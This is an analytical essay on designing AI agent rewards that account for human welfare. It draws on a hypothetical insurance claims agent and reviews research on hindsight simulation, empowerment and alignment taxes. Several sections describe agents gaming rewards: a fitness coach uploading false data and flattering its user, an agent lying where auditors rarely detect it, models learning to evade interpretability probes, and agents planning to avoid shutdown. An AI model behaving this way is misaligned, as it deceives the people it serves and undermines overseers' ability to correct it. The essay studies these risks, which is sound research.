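Liang and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has the judge give its preference only after seeing the result of the customer's decision. A language model simulates both the decision and the result, such as a purchase that turns out to lack 8K resolution. In some runs the judge saw the whole outcome, and in others it saw only part, which is closer to what real customers learn.

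With even partial hindsight, true utility rose through training instead of declining, and it ended above zero. Satisfaction rose too. The researchers also report better utility and satisfaction in an online study with human participants. The chatbot trained with hindsight did better after training on general tests of false statements, flattery and privacy, while the one trained on immediate approval did worse. Both had been trained only on shopping, so the results bear on whether a narrow reward can produce a general habit of honesty.

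The same model judged both conditions, so the improvement came from better information. The insurer could simulate an outcome with perhaps two more model calls per attempt, which would cost about 6 cents in total at the illustrative price, instead of waiting 90 days.

Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulator do little harm, because the chatbot can't influence them through what it tells the customer. This is true of persuasion, but an agent that takes actions can still learn which actions the simulator misjudges. If the simulator wrongly predicts that relatives usually help families whose claims are refused, refusals will look harmless and training will reinforce them. The insurer would occasionally have to compare the simulator's predictions with what happens to real claimants, which brings back some of the cost of following them up.

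### The fitness coach

The fitness coach described earlier, whose mix of heart rate, sleep and steps changes with the user's satisfaction, illustrates what Silver and Sutton call two-level optimisation. The agent maximises the current combination of signals, while a higher-level learning process adjusts that combination to maximise the user's feedback. They hope a small amount of human data will then support a large amount of learning without people. The cost is therefore low where a wearable device already collects the readings.

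They give no formula, but a simple version would be

r = a·(drop in resting heart rate) + b·(hours of sleep) + c·(thousands of steps)

The coach might compare these three plans (the numbers are invented). The weights a, b and c all start at 1, then change to 1, 2 and 0.2 after a complaint.

| Plan | Drop in heart rate | Hours of sleep | Thousands of steps | First score | Score after the complaint |
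|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate walks | 2 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 17.6 |
| Hard daily runs | 3 | 5.5 | 15 | 23.5 | 17 |
| False step data | 0 | 7 | 40 | 47 | 22 |

Suppose the coach has not yet discovered that it can upload false data. It recommends hard runs, and the exhausted user rates their satisfaction 2 out of 5. The upper level then gives more weight to sleep and less to steps, so moderate walks score highest. The feedback has corrected the reward, as Silver and Sutton intended.

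Later the coach discovers that false data scores higher than both honest plans under either set of weights. If the user notices, the upper level can cut the weight on steps to zero. The coach can then gain most from sleep, and ten hours under sedation would score 20, compared with 16 for moderate walks. Another complaint could fix that too. But if the coach tells the user every evening that their progress is remarkable, and the user reports a satisfaction of 5 despite being no fitter, the upper level treats the current weights as a success. The design cannot correct the satisfaction report because it has no measure that ranks above it.

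Byrnes mainly objects that adjusting the weights doesn't help if every setting is dangerous. In his reply he imagines 100 adjustable inputs, including body mass index, profits and Facebook likes, and calls the result "a 100-dimensional snake pit". A capable agent could raise the fitness score by forcing the user to exercise under threat of death. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could steal money to pay for tutors, or bribe the examiner.

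How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A coach that can only send messages can't force its user to exercise, and some settings of the weights may serve that user well. Byrnes's claim that every setting fails is about agents that can make and carry out ambitious plans. He grants that giving such an agent a short-term goal, such as improving fitness over the next hour, might reduce its motive to seize control. But he thinks this would also remove its ability to plan far ahead, which is one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

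### Whether feedback can keep up

The best argument for the two-level design is that people can correct an error when they notice it, without having to foresee it. Silver and Sutton point out that humans manage one another in the same way, by setting goals and changing them when somebody games the system or neglects long-term well-being. They add that an agent learning from experience could recognise when it was causing distress and change its behaviour. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver applies this to the story of a machine that turns the world into paperclips. He argues that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would change course as soon as the paperclips began to upset people. Silver says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research.

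A commenter on Byrnes's article argues that developers may have to solve much of the problem before they can build very capable agents, because agents that game their rewards also produce fake research papers and code that doesn't work. Better methods of specifying rewards could then serve human welfare too.

Byrnes agrees that corrections work for now. He calls the process "the usual agent debugging loop", in which developers train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. He even expects it to remove the obvious lies of current models. But he thinks a much cruder solution is enough to make agents useful. An owner could hold a reward button and press it only after the money had been in the bank for a while. An agent trained this way could earn a lot of money without caring about anyone. The loop fails, he argues, when an agent becomes capable enough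 to expect that people will switch it off or change it, and plans to avoid this.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about future agents. For today's agents, the record supports those who expect feedback to work on errors that someone sees and reports, but unreported errors are already a problem. In the coach's case, the user who gives feedback is also the person who could be physically harmed. The claims agent's user is the insurer, and claimants can't influence the reward unless the insurer gives them a way to do so. Even then, a claimant sees no reason to complain if a letter has wrongly convinced them that their valid claim was hopeless.

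### Keeping people's options open

The rewards so far require somebody to decide what is good for the person. A reward based on empowerment avoids this by measuring how much a person can influence what happens next. The standard definition, for one agent acting alone, is

empowerment = max I(actions; later state)

I is mutual information, which measures how much someone's actions reveal about the result. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If a person can reliably bring about N different results, empowerment is log₂ N bits. A claimant who can choose between repair, cash, an appeal and sending another document has 2 bits, while one with a final refusal and no right of appeal has none.

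Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. They argue that existing training methods often encourage agents to finish tasks on their own instead of helping people reach their goals. Mutual information is hard to compute for long texts, so they used the predictability of the text as a stand-in. When the text is predictable, the programmer's choices carry little information, so the assistant should write that part and then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer.

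The method starts with code that people have written. A language model estimates how likely each next piece is, and the software keeps the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the combined probabilities are 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, the training example ends after the third piece. The assistant then learns to produce such continuations. This requires only existing text and a model to score it, without human ratings or tests.

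In a study, 18 people preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often and deleted 26 percent fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a separate test with a simulated programmer, assistants trained this way raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192 percent over ordinary fine-tuning. The human study is small and covers one kind of work, but it shows that a training signal can help users without anyone specifying their goals.

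The shortcut selects examples to imitate, so it isn't yet a reward that could score a claims agent's actions. A direct empowerment reward could also be gamed, because the mathematical measure counts different results whether or not the person cares about the difference. An agent could add 4 bits of measured empowerment by letting claimants choose among 16 letter designs. People also sometimes prefer fewer choices. A family with a flooded kitchen, for example, may just want the insurer to send a plumber. Designers would also have to decide whose options count, because giving claimants more power to appeal leaves the insurer with less control over the result.

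### Lies and detected lies

All of these candidates are "behaviorist" rewards, a term Byrnes coined in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) for rewards that depend only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Unit tests, profit, human ratings and claimants' bank balances all qualify, as does almost every reward in the research literature. Byrnes argues that such rewards will eventually produce schemers, agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to do serious harm.

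His central case is the one described earlier, in which a penalty for lying reaches only detected lies. Suppose a false statement to a claimant saves the agent time worth g points, auditors detect it with probability p, and the penalty is P points. Lying then raises the expected score whenever

p < g/P

Let g be 0.3 and P be 2, so the threshold is 15 percent. Auditors catch 90 percent of lies that contradict the file, so each of these changes the expected score by 0.3 − 1.8, or −1.5, and training discourages them. Auditors catch only 5 percent of lies told in unrecorded phone calls, so each of these changes the expected score by 0.3 − 0.1, or +0.2, and training encourages them. Raising the penalty to 10 lowers the threshold to 3 percent and deters both, but any lie that auditors catch less often than that still raises the expected score. With a heavy penalty, each false alarm also lowers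 the score more, so the agent may learn to tell claimants as little as possible.

Developers could set traps by staging opportunities to misbehave and secretly monitoring them. Byrnes supports this as a check but doubts that it changes what an agent wants. A prisoner punished for several escape attempts learns which attempts fail, but he still wants to leave and will walk out if a riot leaves the gate open. Byrnes also argues that learning systems handle exceptions easily, so an agent could learn "follow the rules unless nobody will find out" even if "follow the rules" is a simpler lesson. For example, game-playing programs can learn that Pac-Man's ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue.

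The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter in parallel with the agent. Byrnes isn't sure what Christiano meant but guesses that AI assistants would help people catch subtle misbehaviour. In the arithmetic above, the assistants would raise p as the agent became better at hiding things. Byrnes concedes that they might stop an agent of similar ability from drifting very far, but he still thinks imperfect detection teaches the agent to avoid detection. He thinks a learned grader has the same problem, because an agent that can fool a human observer can also fool a model trained on that observer's labels.

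The argument is less certain for language-model agents, because a model already trained on millions of pages about honesty may respond to a penalty for one kind of lie by becoming more honest in general. Liang and colleagues' chatbot is some evidence for this, since it learned to be truthful in a shop setting and was then more truthful in other settings. Byrnes himself extends the argument only to future language models whose abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

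### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes thinks humans prove that a different sort of reward is possible. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he imagines an all-powerful being offering him a small treat for his spouse in exchange for destroying a distant planet full of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out. He explains that just thinking about the victims triggers an unpleasant signal in his brain, as real as the pain of stubbing a toe. A behaviorist reward produces no such signal when the harm is out of sight.

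Byrnes also suggests that the brain might do this with a system that learns to recognise people from faces, voices and touch, and that also responds to thoughts about people who aren't there. The system learns only while somebody is present. If it also learned from thoughts about absent people, it would learn that nothing unpleasant follows from harming them, and compassion for them would fade. Byrnes calls this hypothesis oversimplified, and it still needs experimental support.

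With a comparable reward, if the claims agent inferred from a file that a family with small children had no working kitchen, the inference itself could lower the score for refusing the claim. The advantage is that nobody would have to contact the family afterwards.

In a language model, the closest equivalent would be a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and detects, for example, an intention to deceive. The developer would subtract points whenever the probe responded. Running the probe could take little compute, although connecting it to a large developer's training software might require a lot of engineering. But training would also favour versions of the model that deceive without triggering the probe. Two writers on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, have warned against the practice for this reason, and Mowshowitz calls it "The Most Forbidden Technique".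 The practice would also ruin a tool that developers need to find out what a model is doing.

Byrnes agrees with them about language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he calls the straightforward version of this training "almost definitely a very bad idea" unless probes become so good that no bad thought can escape them. He defends a version modelled on the brain, which in his account stores beliefs and desires separately. The reward would depend on the agent's beliefs but change only its desires, so training would not directly reshape the beliefs to fool the probe. In a correction a week after publication, he added that if the agent happened to hit on a deceptive plan that the probe missed, the reward would still reinforce that plan. He considers the approach worth studying but says it may not work at all.

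### What developers can use now

Nobody has demonstrated a reward that reliably makes an agent care about people, and Byrnes, who works on the question full-time, says he has no good plan for one. Developers of language-model agents need only a reward that is lower when people come to harm. For this they can already use lists of forbidden acts, human approval and AI graders with written standards. Judging an action after simulating its outcome is close to practical. Liang and colleagues made it work with small, openly available models on simple advice tasks, but nobody has shown that it works for an agent handling thousands of real insurance files. Businesses that can contact the people they affect can also measure a sample of real outcomes and use them to check the scores from the other methods.

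The self-adjusting fitness reward is still only a sketch, although developers make similar adjustments by hand between training runs. There is a working method for empowerment rewards in code suggestions, but not yet for office agents. Rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts are a research proposal, and even their main defender here advises against using the obvious version for language models.

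AI graders and simulated outcomes narrow the price gap in premise 1, but the scores they produce are only judgements and predictions. An insurer that wanted its scores to reflect claimants' welfare would have to keep checking them against real claimants' outcomes, and the agent would meanwhile learn from any remaining errors.

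## Whether an unrewarded concern disappears

An insurer might leave claimants' welfare out of the reward, since even an imperfect measure of it takes work to build and keep accurate. Premise 2 of the economic argument is that an agent trained this way ends up indifferent to the people it affects. Economists have long studied a similar problem in employment, where employers pay for the work they can measure and hope employees also do the work they can't. Their models support the premise for an agent that starts with no concern for anyone. Language models start with habits learned from human writing, so whether the premise holds for them depends on what task training does to those habits.

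### Paying for the measurable half of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer pays

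wage = α × measured performance + β

Here β is a fixed salary and α is the extra pay for each unit of measured performance. The worker weighs expected pay against how unpleasant the work is. In the version closest to the claims agent's situation, the unpleasantness depends only on total effort, and the first stretch of work isn't unpleasant. Workers on a fixed salary therefore still do some work, and because they don't mind how they divide it, they follow the employer's wishes.

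Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor and can check whether the job finishes on time, but can't measure the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Without a bonus for finishing on time (α = 0), the contractor does as much work as is pleasant and divides it as the homeowner asks. With any bonus (α > 0), only work toward finishing on time earns extra money, so the contractor stops giving careful advice completely. If the job is worthless without that advice, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

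This all-or-nothing result depends on the contractor having no preference between courtesy and speed. A contractor who liked being courteous would give it up only if the bonus were large enough. Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an exception for complementary tasks. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, paying for test scores does less damage and may even help. Similarly, a letter from the claims agent that clearly names the missing document is kinder and more likely to get a quick reply.

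Some evidence from business fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms which found that the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff, instead of independent representatives, was how hard it was to measure each salesperson's results. In fast food, franchise owners keep at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. These patterns may have other causes too, but they suggest that employers often avoid strong incentives when an important part of the job is hard to measure.

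An AI agent doesn't get tired, but the model assumes only that doing more of one task means doing less of another. The one-day limit creates this tradeoff for the claims agent, because waiting for a claimant's reply risks finishing the file late. The fixed wage is harder to copy. A contractor still works without a bonus, but a developer who drops the reward for finished files also gives up the skill the agent would have gained from reinforcement learning.

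### Dividing one unit of effort

Suppose the claims agent has one unit of effort for each claim and splits it between speed, a, and fairness, b. The true value of its work is √a + √b, so the first bit of effort on either adds more value than the last. An even split gives the highest value, about 1.414. If the reward covers only speed, the agent puts all its effort into speed and the value is 1.

Now suppose the reward is √a + k√b, where k is the weight on fairness. The reward is highest when a = 1/(1 + k²) and b = k²/(1 + k²).

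| Weight on fairness (k) | Speed (a) | Fairness (b) | True value | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.095 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.213 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.342 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.414 | 100% |

Giving fairness half its correct weight recovers about 82 percent of the loss, and giving it a tenth recovers almost a quarter. A developer with an accurate measure of fairness could therefore set its weight badly and still do a lot of good. This depends on the trade-off being smooth. In the storm-damage example, the choice was either-or, and a welfare term worth less than 0.4 changed nothing.

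The figures in the table also depend on the assumption that only fair treatment raises the fairness score. Suppose the agent can also spend effort g on reassuring phrases, and each unit of g raises the score as much as three units of real fairness. At half weight, the reward becomes √a + 0.5√(b + 3g). The agent now spends nothing on real fairness, because the same effort always raises the score more when spent on phrases. It puts about 0.57 of its effort into speed and 0.43 into phrases, and the true value falls to 0.756. The insurer would have done better to reward speed alone. Yet the fairness score has risen from 0.45 to 1.13, so the agent looks fairer than before. Raising the weight to 1 cuts the true value further, to 0.5.

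*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested rewards that give a goal the wrong weight, rewards that measure the wrong thing, and rewards that measure the right thing over too narrow a range. An insurer would make the last mistake if it scored fairness only for claimants who answer its survey. The researchers built nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments, including one for traffic, then trained agents on each and scored the agents on the true reward. Some of the faulty rewards led to poor results on the true one, and sometimes the agents' behaviour changed abruptly as the models got larger. A developer who had tested only a small model could miss such a change.

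Rewarding a useful step can also go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that earns a large reward for reaching its goal but must then wait a long time before it can do so again. If the reward function gives even a little credit for an intermediate step, the agent may earn more by staying at that step forever. Suppose the insurer gives 0.05 for each helpful letter and 1 for closing a file, and closing a file takes as long as writing 40 letters. Writing letters earns twice as much as closing files in the same time, so an agent that maximises its average score never closes a file.

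### What happens to everything left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general result about rewards that leave out some of what a person values. It describes the world by a set of attributes the person values, such as speed and fairness, and the machine's reward covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a minimum.

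Their first theorem states that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum. This follows because if fairness were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise speed, and earn a higher reward, so it would not have settled yet.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad. If the insurer's previous staff wasted most of their effort and managed only 0.3 of speed and 0.1 of fairness, the value of their work was 0.864. An agent that achieved no fairness would still be an improvement, with a value of 1.

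A second theorem gives the conditions under which the machine eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level. Roughly, the trade-offs must become more damaging the further the machine pushes them, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the claims example, fairness can't fall below zero, so the value never drops below 1. If the agent could also threaten claimants or damage their credit records, it could do much more harm.

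Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designer's utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' limited attention keeps the sum of the four squares at or below 100, so the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, and the other two attributes fall to zero, the first two can reach about 7.1 each, for a total of about 14.1. In the example, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the reward covers, so a company that looked only at the early results would think its reward was working.

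The theorems can't establish premise 2, because the model assumes something very close to it. The machine in the model has, in the paper's words, "no inherent connection to the human's utility function", so it starts with w = 0 in the earlier formula T + w·H. The theorems derive the consequences of that assumption, but they don't show whether training turns a language model into such a machine.

The paper also gives two ways to avoid the loss in its model. If the machine must leave every unrewarded attribute unchanged, any gain in reward is a real gain. Nobody knows how to enforce this for a large and partly unknown set of attributes. Alternatively, people can keep changing the reward to cover whatever matters most to them at the time. This works if the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their ability to change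 the reward. An insurer that reviewed its agent's reward every month would be using a rough version of this method.

### The unwritten part of a contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that rewards omit things for much the same reasons as contracts do. People drafting a contract fail to foresee some events, decide that others aren't worth the drafting cost, and leave out terms that no court could check. Reward designers likewise overlook things, decide not to spend more time on them, or lack a technique for teaching them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their reasons include both ignorance and cost, so Byrnes's explanation and the economic one may each account for different gaps in the same reward.

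They also conclude from the multitask model that a developer may need to weaken the reward for what it can measure well, so that a poor measure of something else has some influence. In their example, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed before an unreliable reward for cooperative driving can have much effect. The insurer could do this by replacing its one-day limit with a five-day limit. If only two of the 20 letters in the storm-damage example then got a late reply, instead of eight, writing to the claimant would score 0.9 on average instead of 0.6. A welfare term that favoured writing by just over 0.1 would then be enough to make training reinforce it.

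Human workers, however, often behave decently even where their contract has a gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. It knocks over a vase in its path because the reward covers only boxes. A person whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because the law, the risk of being fired, a bad reputation and guilt all add unwritten terms to the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system would need a similar ability to work out what a community would condemn, and would also have to count that condemnation against an action.

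Language models have since learned a great deal about what people condemn. A model can easily explain why it is unfair to refuse a claim without giving the claimant time to find a receipt. This covers the first half of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal. The second half requires this knowledge to affect what the agent does. Byrnes's distinction between understanding people and caring about them applies here, though a language model gets more than knowledge from human text.

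### What language models inherit

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes concedes that it is implausible that the apparent niceness of today's language models merely hides a scheme. He explains that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. A person who sees a stranger helping someone may or may not want to do the same, but a model trained to predict text in which people help one another will itself produce helpful text in similar circumstances, without needing a motive to imitate them. Kind people in such text usually don't turn on one another as soon as circumstances change, and the model learns this pattern too.

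For language-model agents, then, the relevant version of premise 2 is that task training removes the concern, or the habits of concern, they acquired in pretraining.

Byrnes uses a partly invented example to show how much of a model's competence comes from pretraining. A model with random parameters might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of producing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1 percent, training on human or AI preferences to 1 percent, and training on verifiable rewards to 30 percent. He estimates that pretraining accounts for about 99 percent of a model's competence, though in his example the probability doubles about 156 times during pretraining and about eight times during all later training, which is 5 percent of the total doublings.

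The small share for later training offers limited reassurance, because eight doublings can turn a habit that appears once in a thousand attempts into one that appears in about a quarter of them. Human text includes many liars and bullies as well as kind people, so a pretrained model can already produce ruthless behaviour. Training that rewarded this behaviour could make it common without teaching the model anything new.

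In a 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes describes outcome training as a small addition to imitation. He thinks that it has made models somewhat more ruthless, especially early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, but that developers have largely learned to limit the damage. Liron had recently used a coding agent that worked for a long time, then stopped and waited for the next instruction. This made him slightly less worried, because he had expected a capable agent to take extreme measures even on simple tasks. One user's experience is weak evidence against the idea that outcome training quickly destroys a model's cooperative manner.

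Byrnes still expects outcome training to make models less trustworthy. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he sorts a model's behaviour into three kinds: kind behaviour that stays kind, kind behaviour that would turn into betrayal if the chance arose, and incoherent or bad-tempered behaviour. Training on human preferences removes most of the third kind, but it doesn't change the ratio between the first two because they look the same to raters. Training on verifiable rewards selects whatever succeeds, and he expects this to increase the treacherous share. He compares the process to an exchange rate at which developers trade trustworthiness for competence. In an example with invented numbers, the ratio of reliable to treacherous behaviour might fall from 6:1 to 4:1 while the model became much better at its job.

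Byrnes calls his diagram of these shares oversimplified. He bases it partly on his general argument about reinforcement learning and partly on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He thinks developers can improve the trade-off but doesn't know whether they can eliminate it.

### Faulty graders and sound rewards

The users' reports may have a simpler explanation, which Byrnes also mentions. Early training environments contained bugs that let models succeed by lying and cheating. If a grader gives the claims agent full marks for falsely noting "documents checked", training rewards dishonesty directly, and the agent might become dishonest in other work too. That would be a serious problem, but one caused by a bad grader, which an insurer would have a commercial reason to fix. Premise 2 makes the stronger claim that an agent loses its concern for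 people even when the grader rewards only real success.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against this for mathematics and programming. Earlier researchers had found that ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples can make models less safe even when the examples are harmless. Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. Some had learned from verifiable rewards in mathematics or coding, and others had learned mathematics from worked examples. The researchers gave them 1,418 prompts from five collections, covering hate speech, physical danger and other harmful subjects. One automatic judge rated each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 4, and another decided whether it was harmful.

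Cho and colleagues report that models trained on verifiable rewards became better at reasoning while their safeguards stayed as strong as before or improved. They also compared two training algorithms, two model sizes, and mathematics with coding. In the Tülu project, however, safety scores fell slightly. Cho and colleagues trained their own models on school mathematics and stopped the training early, so the results may not carry over to long commercial runs.

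Their theory helps explain when a sound reward should be harmless. They treat a model as choosing among possible paths through an answer. Training with a drift penalty changes the probabilities as follows:

new probability of a path ∝ old probability × exp(g/β)

Here g is the path's chance of success, and β sets the strength of the penalty, like c in the earlier formula for the training loop. If s is the chance that a path is safe, the change in average safety is at most

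|Cov(s, exp(g/β))| / E[exp(g/β)]

The top line is the covariance, which measures how closely safety and success vary together among the paths the model already takes. If they are unrelated, the covariance is zero and training leaves safety unchanged. They are plausibly unrelated in school mathematics, because whether a model gets a sum right has little to do with whether it is willing to write hate speech.

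It isn't plausible for the claims agent. In the storm-damage example, writing to the claimant made up 62.5 percent of attempts and succeeded less often than refusing at once. Cho and colleagues' formula gives these results for different values of β.

| Drift penalty (β) | Attempts in which the agent writes to the claimant |
|---|---|
| Before training | 62.5% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 3% |

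The grader in this example makes no mistakes. Every immediate refusal complies with the policy and closes the file on time, so it is a success by the insurer's standard. Considerate behaviour becomes rarer because it lowers the score. Dropping the drift penalty, as GLM-5's developers did for its reasoning stage, also removes the term that limits this effect.

Even so, the loss of a considerate habit in one kind of file doesn't prove that the agent has become indifferent. Suppose writing a letter lowers task success by 0.4 and does 1 unit of good for the claimant. An agent with w = 0.3 would refuse to write it, just as one with w = 0 would, because 0.3 is less than 0.4. If the letter lowered task success by only 0.2, the first agent would write it and the second still wouldn't. Researchers could test for this difference by giving a trained agent files where consideration lowers task success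 by various amounts, including zero. Checking whether the agent refuses to write hate speech, which is closer to what Cho and colleagues measured, wouldn't reveal the difference, because an agent could keep all its safeguards against harmful requests and still treat claimants purely as obstacles to closing a file.

Sound task rewards therefore seem able to remove considerate behaviour from situations where it lowers the score. Cho and colleagues' results give no reason to think the effect must spread to everything else the agent does. But even the narrower effect could harm claimants, because their interests matter most in the files where treating them well takes time.

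### Whether the inheritance can last

Byrnes worries more about how much outcome training future models will get. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagines a sealed data centre in which millions of language models work for the equivalent of thousands of years, inventing new sciences as humanity did. They would have to keep changing their own parameters to absorb what they discovered. Human text couldn't guide those changes, because nobody outside would have written about the new fields. The models would need another way to choose which ideas to keep, and he argues that only choosing by results would work for long. The influence of pretraining would shrink with each round of changes, and the models would become more and more ruthless. He doubts that language models can learn in this open-ended way at all, so his argument about them is conditional.

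Some of the commenters disagree. One points out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so evidence that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining may soon be out of date. The same commenter suggests that models built on human imitation might keep human-like goals even as they become better at pursuing them, since people judge actions by their results without all becoming ruthless.

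Another commenter thinks it more than 50 percent likely that developers can preserve a good character by continuing to train for it alongside everything else the model learns. The commenter also suggests that the model could check new lessons against its existing values, as people interpret new experiences in light of their existing beliefs. If the model noticed that a narrow goal it was pursuing conflicted with its deeper values, noticing this would moderate what it learned from succeeding.

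Continuing character training alongside task training would keep its share of the total from shrinking toward zero. Suppose a model starts with 100 units of character training. After 900 units of task training, character training makes up 10 percent of the total, and after 9,900 units it makes up 1 percent. If a tenth of the later training is also character training, the share never falls below 10 percent. Byrnes would reply that this share doesn't determine how much influence character training has, since an objective that determines which ideas survive may override the rest. He is sceptical that character training could prevent this over unlimited amounts of open-ended learning.

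The commenters' proposal is more promising for agents like the insurer's, which learn a limited job from people's instructions. Continued character training works much like the weight k on fairness. A modest amount could preserve a lot of considerate behaviour if its score reflects how the agent treats people, but it could make matters worse if the agent learns to earn a high score with reassuring phrases. The training would also use computing power, and an agent that waited for more claimants to reply would close fewer files on time.

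## The extra cost of a welfare-sensitive reward

Premise 3 of the economic argument is that a welfare-sensitive reward makes the finished agent more expensive. AI safety researchers call this kind of extra cost an alignment tax. They have mostly measured it for goals other than welfare, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Their results range from a loss of about half of a model's accuracy to a small gain.

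### The idea of an alignment tax

The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned rather than unaligned. This cost can include developers' time, computing power and worse performance as well as money. At one extreme, the tax is zero and the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other, aligning the system removes all its usefulness. The forum expects real cases to fall in between.

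According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea of an alignment tax came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano popularised the term. Early sources listed on the EA Forum include a 2017 page by Yudkowsky about added development time and Christiano's conference talk *Current work in AI alignment*, which the forum dates to April 2020. Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies or governments can be willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it, for example by improving the algorithms that are easiest to align.

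Suppose a developer trains two claims agents from the same pretrained model in the same environments, one with a task-completion reward and the other with that reward plus a welfare term. The tax from the choice of reward is the difference between the two agents in cost, performance and release date. Protection against hackers and tests for dangerous abilities don't count, because the developer would pay for them with either agent. Many published figures for "alignment" or "safety" cover much more than this difference.

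### Performance, development and delay

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike describes three kinds of alignment tax. A performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payments to human raters. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned product.

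Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had made similar distinctions from a competitor's point of view. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready about as soon. Kokotajlo counts running costs under cost, while Leike uses them to measure performance. If an aligned model needs T percent more computing in use to match the unaligned one, the tax is T percent. A model that always needs two attempts where one used to be enough has a 100 percent tax. In Leike's other example, a model needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks. He calls this a 40 percent tax, but the extra is 30 percent, because each of those tasks would have taken one attempt anyway.

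For the claims agent, the performance tax is the share of files it no longer closes correctly within a day because it treats claimants more considerately. The development tax is the cost of obtaining the welfare scores and building whatever produces them. The time-to-deployment tax is how much longer training takes because those scores arrive slowly or need checking.

Kokotajlo guesses that a related approach, training the best existing AI systems to have human values, would do very well on performance and fairly well on cost, but would arrive late because it is hard to get right. He calls such comments "mere hot takes". If he is right, the largest drawback could be delay, which a list of prices would leave out.

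### A tax of $15.3 million

Suppose a company sells the claims agent to insurers for $100 million a year. These figures are again illustrative.

| Cost of the welfare term | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 1 million human ratings at $5 each | $5 million |
| Lower task success | 2% of yearly revenue | $2 million |
| Later release | One month of revenue | $8.3 million |
| Total | | $15.3 million |

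The delay makes up more than half of the total. The 2 percent loss would arise if, for example, 5 percent of all files were like the storm-damage claim, where writing to the claimant scored 0.4 less on average than refusing at once, since 5 percent of 0.4 is 0.02.

An AI grader at 2 cents a score would cut the cost of scoring from $5 million to $20,000, but the total would fall by only about a third, to $10.4 million. If the grader also shortened the delay from a month to a week, that would save even more, about $6.5 million, and bring the total to about $3.9 million.

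Waiting for real outcomes can cost a company far more than measuring them. In the earlier example, following up 10,000 claimants and training a model on the results cost $220,000, but holding back the product for the 90 days this takes would lose the company almost $25 million in revenue. It could avoid most of that loss by collecting the outcomes from an agent it already sells, because the delay would then cost only the extra revenue the new version would bring in. If the new version would raise sales by 20 percent, a month's delay would cost $1.7 million instead of $8.3 million.

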